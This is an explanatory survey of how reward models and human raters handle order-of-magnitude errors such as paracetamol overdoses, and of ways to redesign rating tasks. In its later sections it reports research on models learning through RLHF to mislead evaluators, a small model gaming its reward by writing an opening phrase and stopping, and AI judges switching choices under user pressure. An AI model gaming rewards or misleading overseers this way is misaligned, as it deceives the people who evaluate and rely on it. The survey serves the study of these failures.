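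Their central theorem is that no training method based only on ordinal feedback can always find the model the developer would like most. The proof uses two prompts. Suppose model A gives the right paracetamol dose, 300 mg, but misspells a word in a poem, while model B spells the poem correctly but gives an overdose. One developer cares more about the dose and another cares more about the spelling. Both prefer the right dose on the first prompt and the correct spelling on the second, so they would produce identical comparison data. A training method that uses only those data must choose the same model for both developers, so one of them will get the model they like less.

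The theorem rules out a guarantee, but it doesn't show that comparisons usually lead to a bad choice. Even so, win rates don't supply the missing information. Whitfill and Slocum point out that an answer with an obvious spelling mistake and one with recognisably dangerous medical advice would both lose nearly every time, so the Bradley-Terry formula would give both about the same score gap.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, reach a related conclusion by studying raters who differ in ways that the data don't record. Whether a rater noticed the overdose is one such difference. Siththaranjan et al. prove that Bradley-Terry training then ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule that here scores each answer by its average chance of beating the alternatives. In one of their examples, a college-advice chatbot learns to leave out information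 about a grant for poorer students. The information would help those students a lot, but most users are better off and slightly prefer to read about something else, and the training gives the large benefit to the minority no more weight than the majority's slight preference.

Fitting a reward model to numerical values instead gives the average value across raters, and the difference can reverse the result for the hurried raters. Suppose each of the 30 per cent who notice the overdose would pay $100 to replace it with the correct answer, and everyone else would pay $1 for the style they like. The average value of the correct answer over the overdose is:

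0.3 × $100 + 0.7 × (0.2 − 0.8) × $1 ≈ $29.60

A minority who notice a serious error can therefore outweigh a majority who don't. If nobody notices, the average is 60 cents in favour of the overdose, so asking raters for amounts doesn't remove the need for someone to spot the error. Averages are also open to abuse, because a rater who names an enormous sum over a matter of taste could outweigh the majority in the same way. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

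Their proposal keeps the comparisons but has the reward model estimate a range of scores for each answer. An answer that some raters love and others reject gets a wide range, and a cautious developer can train on the low end. They tested this on requests designed to trick a chatbot into harmful replies. A standard reward model scored the harmful reply higher 25 per cent of the time, and one version of theirs, using the low end of its range, did so 13 per cent of the time. An answer with an overdose that a third of raters catch might also get a wide range, though they didn't test wrong figures.

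### Asking raters what an improvement is worth

To collect cardinal feedback, Whitfill and Slocum hired five people to judge more than 25,000 pairs of answers and state the most they would hypothetically pay to get the better answer instead of the worse one. The raters said naming an amount made each judgement take about 6 to 10 per cent longer.

In the first experiment, raters compared two imaginary models that differed on only three prompts. They gave a choice and an amount for each prompt, then said which model they preferred overall. Across 401 cases, training on the amounts favoured the rater's preferred model 90.3 per cent of the time, compared with 83.3 per cent for ordinary direct preference optimization. The two methods disagreed in only 48 of the 401 cases. Raters may also have added up their three amounts before giving an overall verdict, which would raise the figure for training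 on amounts.

The second experiment used another model's scores in place of human judgements. Training on the size of the difference between scores produced answers that the scoring model rated 50 per cent higher, on average, than those produced by training only on which answer scored higher. But the score differences were perfectly consistent, unlike human estimates.

The third experiment trained a small language model on the real human amounts:

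| Share of cases in which the model favoured the preferred answer | Trained on choices | Trained on amounts |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| Pairs weighted by the amounts people stated | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Pairs that differed in substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Pairs that differed in style | 66.7% | 55.6% |

Training on amounts shifted learning from style toward substance, which is what a developer worried about wrong doses would want. But both methods still did worse than chance on pairs that differed in substance. An automated judge classified the pairs as differing in substance or style, and it may have misclassified some.

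The human amounts were also noisy. On a small set of pairs that several raters judged, their answers matched only about 67 per cent of the time. The experiments show that amounts can carry information about importance, but none isolated magnitude errors, so they don't show that raters would assign a suitably high amount to an overdose.

### Why developers prefer comparisons

Comparisons became standard partly because people seem to be better at them than at giving scores. Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014), in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, ran seven experiments on Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks, with 100 people in each. Some participants estimated quantities directly, while others saw the same items in pairs and picked the larger. The researchers then turned the estimates into comparisons and counted the mistakes. Five of the tasks had known answers:

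| Task | Mistakes when comparing | Mistakes when estimating | Median time comparing | Median time estimating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Areas of circles | 6% | 18% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Ages from photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Distances between cities | 17% | 46% | 84 s | 305 s |
| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 31% | 66 s | 134 s |
| Number of spelling mistakes | 40% | 46% | 144 s | 525 s |

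People who estimated the distances put them in the right order only slightly more often than chance. Those who compared them did far better in less than a third of the time, so people evidently don't compare two distances by estimating each and subtracting.

A comparison still carries less information than an estimate, because it has only two possible outcomes. In Shah and colleagues' models, the error in the final result shrinks at the same rate with either method as the number of judgements grows, so the better method depends on how noisy each judgement is. When they combined the answers of five people, comparisons gave about half the squared error of estimates for city distances (0.168 against 0.330, on a common scale). For spelling mistakes, the errors were nearly equal, at 0.358 for comparisons and 0.350 for estimates.

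This is good evidence for asking people to compare, but it only partly applies to wrong figures. The participants had to say which of two quantities was larger. A rater who sees 300 mg and 3,000 mg already knows which is larger, but needs to know which is right. The experiments also measured how noisy people's judgements were, which doesn't capture a preference for polish that most raters share.

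Shah's results and Whitfill and Slocum's argument conflict less than they seem to, because a rater who puts a value on swapping one answer for another is still comparing the two. If raters record both their choice and the amount, the developer can use the choices alone when the amounts turn out to be unreliable.

### Recording the strength of a preference

The marks for "how much better" on many rating forms are already a rough kind of cardinal feedback, and developers have tried several ways of using them. Meta's *Llama 2* (2023) report describes a margin, an extra lead that the reward model has to give the preferred answer. The loss for each comparison becomes:

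loss = −ln σ(g − m)

Here g is the preferred answer's lead, and in one version the margin m was 3 for "significantly better", 2 for "better", 1 for "slightly better" and 0 for a negligible difference. The margin helped most on pairs whose answers were easy to tell apart. A year later, in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta reported that it had dropped the margin because its benefit shrank as the data grew.

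NVIDIA's *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) multiplies the whole loss by the strength of the preference instead, so a strong preference counts up to three times as much as a slight one. Suppose the hurried raters who notice the overdose mark the correct answer "significantly better", with a weight of 3, and everyone else marks their choice "slightly better", with a weight of 1. The learned gap becomes:

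ln[(0.30 × 3 + 0.14 × 1) ÷ (0.56 × 1)] ≈ 0.62

The correct dose now scores higher, with the same raters and detection rate. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) describes weights of 10, 3 and 1 for large, medium and small differences in quality. Using the weight of 10 would raise the gap to 1.72.

The benefit of weighting by preference strength depends on raters saving the strongest mark for serious errors. If raters who miss the overdose and like the headings also mark their choice "significantly better", the gap falls to −0.48, which is worse than ignoring strength. *HelpSteer2-Preference* argues that weighting protects against labelling mistakes, because raters make more of them when two answers are close in quality. That is plausible for close calls, but a rater who misses an extra zero may have no doubts about the choice.

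Developers also have to choose the weights by hand. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) instead had the reward model learn from the data how large a score gap corresponds to each mark. On a standard test, this model put 282 pairs in the wrong order, compared with 433 for an ordinary Bradley-Terry model. In the pairs it got wrong, it scored the worse answer 0.5 points higher on average, compared with 3.8 for the Bradley-Terry model. Some of the reduction in the size of errors may come from a narrower range of scores overall, because the method also restrains how far apart the cut-offs between marks can grow.

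None of these methods can separate two errors that both get the strongest mark on the form. Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences*, avoid the scale by asking raters which of two preferences is stronger. A rater who prefers 300 mg to 3,000 mg, and a correct spelling to a misspelling, would say which choice matters more. The reward model then has to leave a wider gap between the scores of the two answers in that pair. Raters can answer the same question about ever larger errors by making comparisons, which people did more reliably in Shah's experiments.

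The method improved the answers of small language models, but the judgements of strength came from automated judges, so it isn't known how well people would make them. Training also needed a cap on the gaps to stay stable. If both gaps exceeded the cap, a thousandfold overdose would again count for no more than a tenfold one.

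## Tests of reward models and of AI systems trained on human approval

The mathematics of preference learning implies that a reward model can score a well-written answer that recommends an overdose above one that gives the correct dose. A researcher could test this in real reward models by taking an answer that recommends 300 mg of paracetamol, changing the figure to 3,000 mg and then 300,000 mg, and recording how far the score falls each time. No published study appears to have run this exact test. Researchers have come closest by changing the numbers in questions, putting various kinds of error into answers, and flipping the labels that reward models learn from. They have also checked whether people accept more wrong answers from a model after it has been trained on human approval.

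### Changing the numbers in the question

Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, tested reward models that score solutions to maths problems. These models learn from solutions marked right or wrong instead of from raters' preferences, and the score estimates the chance that a solution is correct. The researchers scored 32 solutions to each question, then replaced the numbers in the question with random ones and scored the same solutions again.

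Of the paper's three changes to questions, this one moved the scores most, especially on a set of school word problems. Replacing the question with a different one moved them less, and deleting it moved them least. The paper shows these results as density plots without averages, and the plots show how far the scores moved but not whether they rose or fell.

Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Under Attack*, ran a similar test and did report averages. In one of their questions, Jeff works 3 miles away and walks there and back 5 times a week. They changed this to 8 miles and 7 times, and kept a solution that still used the old numbers. The table gives the average change in score for two mid-sized maths reward models, on a scale from 0 to 1:

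| Change | Qwen2.5-Math-PRM | Skywork-o1-Open-PRM |
|---|---|---|
| Solution reworded | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| Solution made wordier | −0.01 | −0.03 |
| Different numbers in the question | −0.85 | −0.45 |
| False assumption added to the solution | −0.78 | −0.15 |
| Question deleted | −0.07 | −0.20 |

Changes in wording had little effect on either model, while changed numbers had a strong effect, as a developer would want. But a reward model can detect this kind of mismatch just by comparing the question with the solution. That comparison would miss a wrong figure that isn't in the question, such as a dose of 150 mg per kilogram.

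Adding a false assumption is more like a magnitude error, because it changes the solution itself. The Skywork model scored solutions with a false assumption only 0.15 points lower, a third of the drop for mismatched numbers.

Xu and colleagues conclude that reward models mainly judge whether a solution is internally consistent, and that the question matters little. The second conclusion is less well supported than it appears, because removing the question eliminated a substantial share of the accuracy gained by using a reward model. When a reward model picked the best of 16 solutions from a strong maths model, average accuracy was 66.5 per cent with the question and 66.1 per cent without it. The maths model scored 64.4 per cent without this selection, so removing the question eliminated about a fifth of the 2.1-point gain. In a test with a weaker maths model and a different reward model,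 picking from eight solutions raised accuracy from 24.8 to 35.2 per cent with the question, but only to 32.2 per cent without it, which reduced the gain by nearly 30 per cent.

Neither paper reports whether larger changes to a number lower the score more. Changing 3 miles to 8 is much less than a tenfold change. If an error of that size lowered a score by 0.85, the score could barely fall further for a thousandfold error.

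### Changing the answer

The closest case to a magnitude error in actual training is in *ConRub-Med* (2026), where an automated judge checked answers to a medical question against seven criteria. The judge marked two answers as meeting all seven and gave both the full reward of 1.0, although one contained a unit-conversion error. Either no criterion covered the conversion or the judge applied one incorrectly.

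The system breaks such ties by having the judge compare two answers directly, in both orders, and in this case the judge picked the same answer each time. However, these comparisons happen only if all eight answers to a question have the same reward. If one of the others had failed a single criterion, the judge would not have compared any of them, and the answer with the unit error would have kept full marks. The paper chose this single case as an illustration, so it can't show how often such errors get through.

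*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) suggests why rubrics might reward a wrong figure. Researchers altered answers to 300 clinical cases and recorded how the reward changed. Naming a concrete item without analysing it earned a high reward, while naming only the general topic earned none. If judges treat doses the same way, "give 3,000 mg" could earn credit for being specific even if the dose is wrong. The paper also notes that each criterion has a fixed reward however hard it is to meet, so a correct decision about how urgently a patient needs care can earn the same as a reminder to drink water.

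Some reward models score each step of a solution separately, which should make a wrong figure easier to isolate, but the score can depend heavily on the model. *The Bidirectional Process Reward Model* (2025) gives two examples, using one reward model that read solutions from start to finish and another that read them from end to start. The first model gave a serious calculation error a score of 0.46, and the second gave it 0.05. For another arithmetic mistake, the scores were 0.01 and 0.63. A developer who used only one of these models would have penalised one mistake heavily and the other much less.

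A high detection rate can be misleading for reward models, as it can for people. In *MedPRMBench* (2026), a medical reward model flagged 83.8 per cent of wrong reasoning steps but also many correct ones. It scored 56.1 out of 100 on a measure that counts both missed errors and false alarms.

*RM-Bench* (2024) is designed much like the paracetamol pair. For its chat questions, a language model wrote a correct answer and then a version with factual errors added, and people checked both. *RightDiff* (2026), which still uses the benchmark, explains that *RM-Bench* tests whether reward models miss small differences in content and whether polish affects their judgments. The design suits a test of order-of-magnitude errors, but the benchmark groups wrong figures with all other factual errors.

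Tests with planted errors may also make reward models look better than they are. In developing a factual test, *RewardBench 2* (2025) found that reward models had more trouble with mistakes that language models made naturally than with mistakes the language models were told to make. A planted overdose might stand out because the rest of the answer still fits the right dose. For instance, an answer changed from 300 mg to 3,000 mg might still describe the dose as "three 100 mg tablets". A model that makes the error itself is more likely to make the rest of the answer consistent with it.

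A reward model may miss a tenfold error even if language models can register one. Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026), in *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, planted errors in the early steps of arithmetic problems, including results multiplied by ten and results in the wrong unit. They trained a simple classifier on the internal activity of small language models as the models worked on the next step. Given one problem with an error and one without, the classifier identified the one with the error more than 98 per cent of the time. The models' stated confidence was almost useless for this. These were not reward models, and the figure pools five kinds of error. But developers usually build reward models from language models, so better labels might be enough to bring out a sensitivity that is already there.

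### Swapped choices and flipped labels

*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) followed the problem from raters to reward models in three experiments. In the first, 50 people recruited online each compared 20 pairs of AI answers. After some choices, a new page showed them the answer they had picked and asked why it was better. On four of the 20 pairs, the page secretly showed the answer they had rejected instead.

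Participants objected to only 18 of the 200 swaps, so 91 per cent went unnoticed (95 per cent confidence interval 86.2 to 94.2). Of the 50 participants, 39 missed all four of their swaps. One person had chosen an answer explaining how the planet Venus came to be associated with Lucifer. The page then showed a muddled answer that called Lucifer a planet, and the person praised it as "specific and accurate".

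That person was in the minority, as only 42 of the 200 explanations drew on the swapped answer. Another 69 fitted the answer the writer had actually chosen, which suggests that many people wrote from memory without reading the page closely. A further 71, such as "Good response. I like it", were too vague to show which answer the writer meant.

The 91 per cent figure doesn't measure how many labels are wrong, because the swaps came after people had chosen, and a real rating site doesn't make them. The result does suggest that many raters keep only a loose impression of the answer they picked. A rater who had worked out 300 mg would probably notice 3,000 mg on the next page, but none of the tasks involved calculation. More direct evidence about label quality is that participants' choices agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56.1 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent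 expected by chance.

In the second experiment, Wu tested fifteen automated judges in a similar way. Each judge chose between two answers and gave its reasons, and the experimenter then thanked it for choosing the other one. Nine judges accepted the false choice at most 1.5 per cent of the time, and the other six accepted it between 4.1 and 33 per cent of the time. Having their own written reasons to refer to seems to have helped some judges reject the false choice. When the judges had given only a letter, four accepted it significantly more often, and DeepSeek-R1's rate rose from 1.5 to 51.7 per cent.

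Open pressure changed judges' choices far more often than the trick did. When the experimenter named the judge's real choice but said the other answer was much better, the median judge switched 91.4 per cent of the time. Nobody argues with a judge in an ordinary training run, so this matters mainly where the judge can see a user's opinion. For example, a judge might defer in the same way to a parent who writes "I think it's 3,000 mg". The fifteen models tested were mostly small or are now old, and did not include the strongest models of 2026.

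The third experiment measured how bad labels affect a reward model. Wu took 160,800 pairs from HH-RLHF, the early Anthropic dataset, and swapped the preferred and rejected answers in a random share of them. He trained two small reward models on the altered data, one with 86 million parameters and one with 2 billion, and tested them on 8,552 other pairs. The standard measure is accuracy, the share of test pairs in which the preferred answer gets the higher score. He also measured the margin, the preferred answer's average lead in score.

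The smaller model's margin halved when 16.3 per cent of the labels were flipped, and the larger model's halved at 32.6 per cent. Accuracy changed little, falling in the smaller model by 0.9 percentage points with 10 per cent of labels flipped, 2.5 points with 20 per cent and 4.5 points with 30 per cent. This is roughly what the theory of random label errors predicts.

A smaller margin isn't necessarily harmful, because a developer can partly make up for it by weakening the penalty for drifting from the starting model. Wu tested the practical effect by having the reward models pick the best of up to 64 answers to each of 200 prompts, then scoring the picks with a reward model trained on the unflipped labels. The benefit of picking shrank as more labels were flipped and disappeared at 50 per cent, as it had to, because labels that are half wrong carry no information. A more worrying result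 is that every reward model, including the one trained with 50 per cent of labels flipped, gave its picks higher scores the more answers it could pick from. That model also tended to score longer answers higher, a bias that would favour a long, polished answer that recommends an overdose.

The damage depended as much on which labels were wrong as on how many. Flipping the labels on the 30 per cent of pairs with the widest margins left most of the signal intact, but flipping those on the 30 per cent with the narrowest margins nearly destroyed it. Two answers that differ only in a dose would probably have a narrow margin, but such pairs would be a tiny share of any dataset, so they could not do this much damage overall.

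### How a good average hides wrong figures

The damage from missed magnitude errors should be concentrated in a few answers, so overall accuracy is a poor way to detect it. In the earlier example, about one pair in fifty paired a wrong figure with a right one, assuming that every prompt called for a figure. In a test set the size of Wu's, that is 171 pairs. A reward model that misjudged all of them would score 2 percentage points lower than one that judged them all correctly, a smaller loss than the smaller model suffered when 20 per cent of its labels were flipped. If only one prompt in ten called for a figure, there would be 17 such pairs and the loss would be 0.2 points, too small to distinguish from chance variation, which is about half a point either way in a test of this size.

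A developer would also learn little from looking at those 17 pairs, because a reward model that guessed would get at least 12 of them right about 7 per cent of the time. A developer needs a test with many more wrong figures than a random sample of prompts would supply.

Accuracy can also stay level because changes cancel out. When 10 per cent of the labels were flipped, the smaller model in Wu's experiment ranked 11.3 per cent of the test pairs differently from the model trained on clean labels. Accuracy fell by only 0.9 points because about 6.1 per cent of pairs went from right to wrong while 5.2 per cent went from wrong to right. Some of those changes may be ordinary variation between training runs. But accuracy could also stay steady if a reward model got better at judging poems and worse at judging doses.

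A published overall score can hide a judge's failure to notice wrong numbers. *BabelJudge* (KC, 2026) spoiled good answers in five ways, one of which was to change their numbers by random amounts, and had a small automated judge choose between the original and the spoiled version. In English, the judge chose the original 81.5 per cent of the time. It would have got the same score by choosing at random when the numbers were changed and correctly 89 per cent of the time otherwise. The paper doesn't report the five results separately, so readers can't tell how well the judge did on changed numbers.

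*Where the Verifier Fails* (2026) gave answers that were off by one to programs that check maths. One simple program accepted 16 per cent of them. It rejected every wrong answer when the correct one was below 10,000 and accepted every wrong answer when it was 10,000 or more. These were not order-of-magnitude errors, and an error of one in 10,000 is harmless for most purposes. But the failure depended entirely on the size of the correct answer, and the researchers found this only because they sorted the results by size.

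### Training on approval

All these tests examine only the reward model or the judge. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, had people check a language model's answers from before and after RLHF. In one task, the model answered a question about a long story by choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. Evaluators had three minutes to decide which option was right. In the other, the model wrote a program, and evaluators with programming experience had ten minutes to test it.

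Training made evaluators approve more answers in all three versions of the experiment, by 6 to 14 percentage points, but the answers were hardly more often correct. People also accepted wrong answers more often:

| Task | Source of the reward | Wrong answers accepted before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Story questions | Reward model trained on judgements of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Story questions | Reward model trained on general chat preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
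| Programs | Passing two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Wen and colleagues based the programming reward on a pilot study, in which evaluators wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests for each program and avoided complicated inputs such as large integers. The reward therefore went to any program that passed the two easiest tests in the official set. A program that worked for 5 and 12 but failed for 5 billion could earn the full reward. In one example, a program from the trained model passed every test that evaluators wrote but only 26.8 per cent of the official ones.

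The evaluators may have avoided large integers just to save time, and the study doesn't report how many programs failed because of large integers. Still, they tested with numbers they found easy, and many participants in the number-line experiments made mistakes with large numbers. Even a competent evaluator with ten minutes could miss an error that appears only at large values when testing this way.

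The study became a standard citation for the danger of training on approval, but its story-question results now look much weaker. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, examined its code and found that training had cut the stories so short that 86 to 88 per cent of the questions were unanswerable. The reward model was not given the stories, so it could not check whether the answers were correct. The language model therefore could not learn to answer correctly, and training could improve little except how persuasively it argued.

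Chandna and colleagues repeated one of the three versions of the experiment by Wen's team with full stories, a newer language model and a few other changes. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent during training, and higher rewards went with better answers. When they removed the stories, accuracy stayed near chance but didn't fall as rewards rose, so the original result may have depended on the older model too. They did not repeat the human evaluations or retrain the programming model, but they found that training had also cut off about a third of the programming problems. According to Chandna and colleagues, Wen's team defended the missing information as realistic because human evaluators often can't check everything either.

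That defence has some merit for magnitude errors. A reward model without the story is much like a rater without a dose reference, and neither can reward the right answer except by luck. But the language model in the original experiment also lacked the story, whereas a current model usually knows the dose of paracetamol. Nobody has tested a model that knows the figure with a judge who can't check it. Such a model has less reason to start giving wrong figures, because giving the right one puts it at no disadvantage, but approval would do little to correct the figures it gets wrong.

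Later work that does not rely on cut-off stories supports the general worry. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) found that RLHF raised the share of answers with the top rating to more than 80 per cent, while misleading language became more common. On political questions, unverified claims rose by 4.2 per cent. The study measured language such as empty rhetoric and vague wording, but did not look for wrong quantities.

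Penalising wrong numbers heavily doesn't solve the problem by itself. Tiwari and colleagues trained a small language model on hard competition problems, using reward models' scores as the only reward. With a Skywork reward model, the score rose from about 0.1 to over 0.8 while accuracy never passed 4 per cent. With the Qwen model, which had reacted most strongly to changed numbers, the score reached 1.0 within 100 steps and accuracy fell to zero. The language model had learned to write "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step" and stop, which avoided wrong numbers by giving none. The problems were too hard for such a small model, which gave it an unusually strong incentive to give up, but a chatbot could learn a milder version of this habit by telling every parent to ask a pharmacist and never giving a dose.

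## Trials of rewriting numbers and redesigning the rating task

The quality of a reward model is limited by the quality of its labels, so one remedy for wrong figures is to help raters label them better. A developer can try to do this without giving raters a checking tool, either by changing how figures appear on the screen so that wrong ones are easier to recognise, or by changing the questions on the rating form. Researchers have tested the first approach on thousands of people reading news stories, but not on raters of AI answers. They have tried parts of the second on people judging AI output, mostly for other purposes.

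### Comparison phrases

Microsoft researchers have worked on "perspectives", short phrases that restate a figure as a ratio, a rank or an amount in another unit. Microsoft's example is the figure of 300 million firearms owned by Americans. Few people can say whether that number is plausible, but it is easier to judge and remember as about one firearm for every person in the country.

Barrio, Goldstein and Hofman (2016), in *Improving Comprehension of Numbers in the News*, recruited people online to write phrases meant to make figures in news articles easier to understand. They tested the phrases in three randomised experiments with more than 3,200 participants. The phrases made participants substantially better at recalling figures they had read, estimating figures they had not read, and detecting figures that the researchers had altered.

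The improvement in detecting altered figures is the best evidence that rewriting could help raters. But the experiments covered only a handful of phrases, as Cao, Spatharioti and colleagues (2023) point out in *Comparing scalable strategies for generating numerical perspectives*. People had written those phrases for figures already in the news. Nobody knows in advance whether a figure in an AI answer is right, so software would have to calculate the phrase from whatever the answer states. If the answer put the number of firearms at 3 billion, which is ten times too high, the phrase would be "about nine for every person", and most readers would doubt it. If it said 30 million, which is ten times too low, the phrase would be "about one for every eleven people", and many would accept it.

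Riederer, Hofman and Goldstein followed this up in *To Put That in Perspective* (2018), with more than 1,000 participants, and found that the comprehension benefits lasted six weeks. Familiar references and simple multiples worked best. Americans understood the area of Pakistan better as twice California than as five times Georgia, although the Georgia comparison is more accurate.

The results for physical measurements are weaker. *Improving Comprehension of Measurements Using Concrete Re-expression Strategies* (Hullman, Kim and colleagues, 2018) presents tools that compare weights and volumes with those of familiar objects. Readers rated the tools as helpful, but *Round Numbers Can Sharpen Cognition* (Nguyen, Hofman and Goldstein, 2022) reports that the comparisons did not reliably make readers' estimates more accurate.

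*Communicating large amounts*, an article for data journalists, describes an online game whose results seem to contradict Barrio's. Players chose between answers that differed by factors of ten and were given as numerals, in words or as comparisons, such as "the lifetime earning of an average employee" for €1 million. Across more than 32,000 questions, players chose correctly about two thirds of the time, and did significantly worse with comparisons than with plain figures.

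However, the game replaced the figures with comparisons, whereas Barrio's phrases appeared alongside them. Some comparisons also worked very well. Only about 40 per cent of players recognised the budget of the French central government when they saw the amount, but about 80 per cent did when they saw "twice the budget of Spain". They didn't need to know Spain's budget, because they could assume that two fairly similar countries spend similar amounts. When the game compared the budget of the European institutions with Sweden's, only 30 per cent got it right, slightly fewer than guessing would produce. A phrase for raters should therefore keep the original figure and compare it with something they already have a rough sense of.

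Rounding numbers is a simpler change. Nguyen and colleagues had 1,300 people read news extracts containing either exact figures, such as 41,282, or rounded ones, such as 40,000. They counted a recalled figure as correct if it was within 10 per cent of the exact figure, whichever version people had read. Those who read rounded figures were more than 20 percentage points more likely to recall them correctly. Rounding could help a rater remember a figure from one long answer while reading the other, but it wouldn't show which figure was wrong.

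### Producing the phrases automatically

People can write phrases for a few news stories, but a developer would need them for tens of thousands of answers. Cao and colleagues compared three ways of producing phrases for sums of money. For $100 million, the three methods gave results like these:

| Method | Phrase |
|---|---|
| Divide by the US population | About $0.30 per person in the United States |
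| Choose from a list compiled by crowd workers | About the cost of a private high-end jet |
| Match a database entry to the sentence | About 0.01% of the United States military budget |

The list was expensive to compile because only 34 of the 145 reference objects that crowd workers proposed were both helpful and accurate. The database held 4,228 objects, and a model ranked them partly by how well they fitted the sentence and how familiar they were likely to be.

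In the main test, 62 people imagined they were writing news articles and chose which phrase, if any, to add. They added one 65 per cent of the time, choosing the population phrase and the database phrase 24 per cent of the time each and the crowd workers' phrase 17 per cent. The researchers put the population rule and the crowd workers' list into a widely used online word processor but had yet to pilot the database method.

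This test shows that writers like the phrases, but it doesn't show that readers catch more errors with them. The table also shows how a phrase can mislead. Comparing $100 million to thirty cents per person makes it look trivial, while comparing it to a private jet makes it look extravagant. Neither comparison helps a rater decide whether $100 million is the right figure. Phrases can also be inaccurate. Nguyen and colleagues give the example of 7,700 pounds as "about the weight of a car", but an ordinary car weighs roughly half that.

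### The paracetamol answer, rewritten

For a dose, the obvious rule is to divide by the child's weight. The rating screen could show the two answers like this:

- 300 mg (15 mg per kg; usual range 10 to 15 mg per kg)
- 3,000 mg (150 mg per kg; usual range 10 to 15 mg per kg)

The division alone would help little if the rater doesn't know how many milligrams per kilogram is normal. The rater also needs the usual range, which somebody has to provide, and a wrong range could do real harm. If the software gave the range as 100 to 150 mg per kg, the overdose would look normal.

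Readers need less medical knowledge to judge a dose expressed in tablets. A dose of 3,000 mg is six adult paracetamol tablets of 500 mg each, which many parents would recognise as too much for a small child. The levothyroxine error becomes even more obvious, because 100 milligrams is a thousand tablets of 100 micrograms.

A small improvement might be enough. In the earlier calculation, hurried raters who liked polished answers caught 30 per cent of the overdoses, and the reward model scored the overdose above the correct dose. Raising their detection rate to 40 per cent would reverse that order. No one appears to have tested phrases on people comparing AI answers, so it is unknown whether they could achieve this.

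### Ten minutes with a piece of string

A developer could also train the raters without changing the figures. Guay and colleagues tried a short exercise with 52 students at the University of Richmond. An instructor gave each student in the exercise group a five-foot string and explained that a billion bacteria would fit along it side by side. The students then shaded the part they thought a million bacteria would cover. On average they shaded 9.74 per cent of the string, about six inches. The correct length was a thousandth of the string, about 1.5 millimetres.

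The instructor then had them fold the string in half to see where 500 million belonged, and explained that each step from thousand to million to billion multiplies by a thousand. A control group watched an unrelated video. Both groups placed numbers on lines from a thousand to a billion before the session, immediately after it and eight weeks later.

Both groups became more accurate, and the gains were still there at eight weeks. The exercise group improved more, but the difference was not statistically significant. Most of the gain may have come from doing the number-line task, but both groups did it, so the trial could not test this.

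The exercise had a clearer effect on how students judged budget cuts. They rated the impact of real cuts, such as $58 billion from a deficit of $1.33 trillion. The exercise group lowered its ratings by three quarters of a standard deviation, while the control group's ratings hardly changed. Such a cut has no correct rating, but the result suggests that brief training can change how much weight people give to a large number as well as where they place it on a line.

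The same string could represent doses for raters. If its full length stood for 100 milligrams of levothyroxine, the correct dose of 100 micrograms would cover 1.5 millimetres. If it stood for 3,000 mg of paracetamol, the correct dose would cover six inches. This might persuade raters to treat a unit error as serious, but it wouldn't tell them which dose was right.

### Changing what the form asks

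The evidence on redesigning the rating task comes mostly from studies with other aims:

| Change | Tried on people judging AI output? |
|---|---|
| A separate question on each figure | Partly: crowd workers marked factual errors in general |
| A severity scale | Partly: five raters put a money value on their preferences |
| Planted errors | Yes, to study people, but not as a routine check on raters |
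| Raters with expertise | Yes, but without a lay group for comparison |
| More time | No trial described here varied it |

A separate question would make the rater consider the dose before giving an overall verdict. Asking only whether an answer contains factual errors doesn't seem to be enough. The crowd workers in Hosking's study were asked that question, paid double and told to look things up, but they still marked far fewer errors than the researchers found. One proposal is to point to "3,000 mg" and ask whether it is right for a 20 kg child. Another is to ask for the rater's own estimate before showing either answer, so that the stated dose can't influence it.

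The form should also let raters say that they can't tell. Suppose half of the hurried raters who miss the overdose choose this option, and the developer leaves their choices out of the training data. Of every 100 raters, 30 notice the error and pick the correct dose, 7 pick it for its plainer style, 28 pick the overdose and 35 drop out. The learned gap becomes:

ln(37 ÷ 28) ≈ 0.28

It was −0.24 before, so the correct dose now scores higher even though raters are no better at spotting the error. This depends on raters admitting when they don't know, which they are unlikely to do if the developer pays them only for definite answers.

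If 40,000 comparisons contain four figures each and a rater spends a minute on every figure, separate questions would add about 2,700 hours of work. At £13 an hour, that would cost about £35,000. This is modest compared with the hundreds of thousands of dollars that serious data collection can cost, but specialists would charge much more.

False alarms are a bigger problem. The people who checked altered numbers in the BeNEDect passages marked 7 per cent of correct numbers as wrong. If a rater did the same with an answer containing ten correct figures, and the mistakes were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be:

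1 − 0.93¹⁰ ≈ 52%

With two figures it would be about 14 per cent. A developer who penalised every marked figure would therefore teach the model to give fewer figures. In Appelman's experiment with 300 readers, reported in *Numbers in News Articles*, those who thought they had seen an error rated the article and its source lower, whether or not the error was there. A marked figure should therefore be checked again before the answer's score is lowered.

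### Severity scales

On many forms, raters already mark how much better one answer is, but a rater who loves an answer's headings can give it the strongest mark. With a severity scale, raters would instead judge what could happen to someone who acted on the answer, choosing from levels such as "no harm", "needs medical treatment" and "could be fatal", so attractive headings would not count. The scale would also distinguish 30 mg of paracetamol from 3,000 mg, although the two have the same log error.

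Named outcomes might also keep a rater from running out of low marks for worse errors. The rater could assign 3,000 mg and 30,000 mg to different levels of harm even if both answers deserved the lowest mark for quality. Telling those levels apart takes medical knowledge, and a rater who hasn't noticed the error will mark both answers as harmless.

In the closest test, by Whitfill and Slocum, naming an amount of money added little time to each judgement. A single question about harm may also add little time, though its answers could be as noisy as those amounts were.

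### Planted errors

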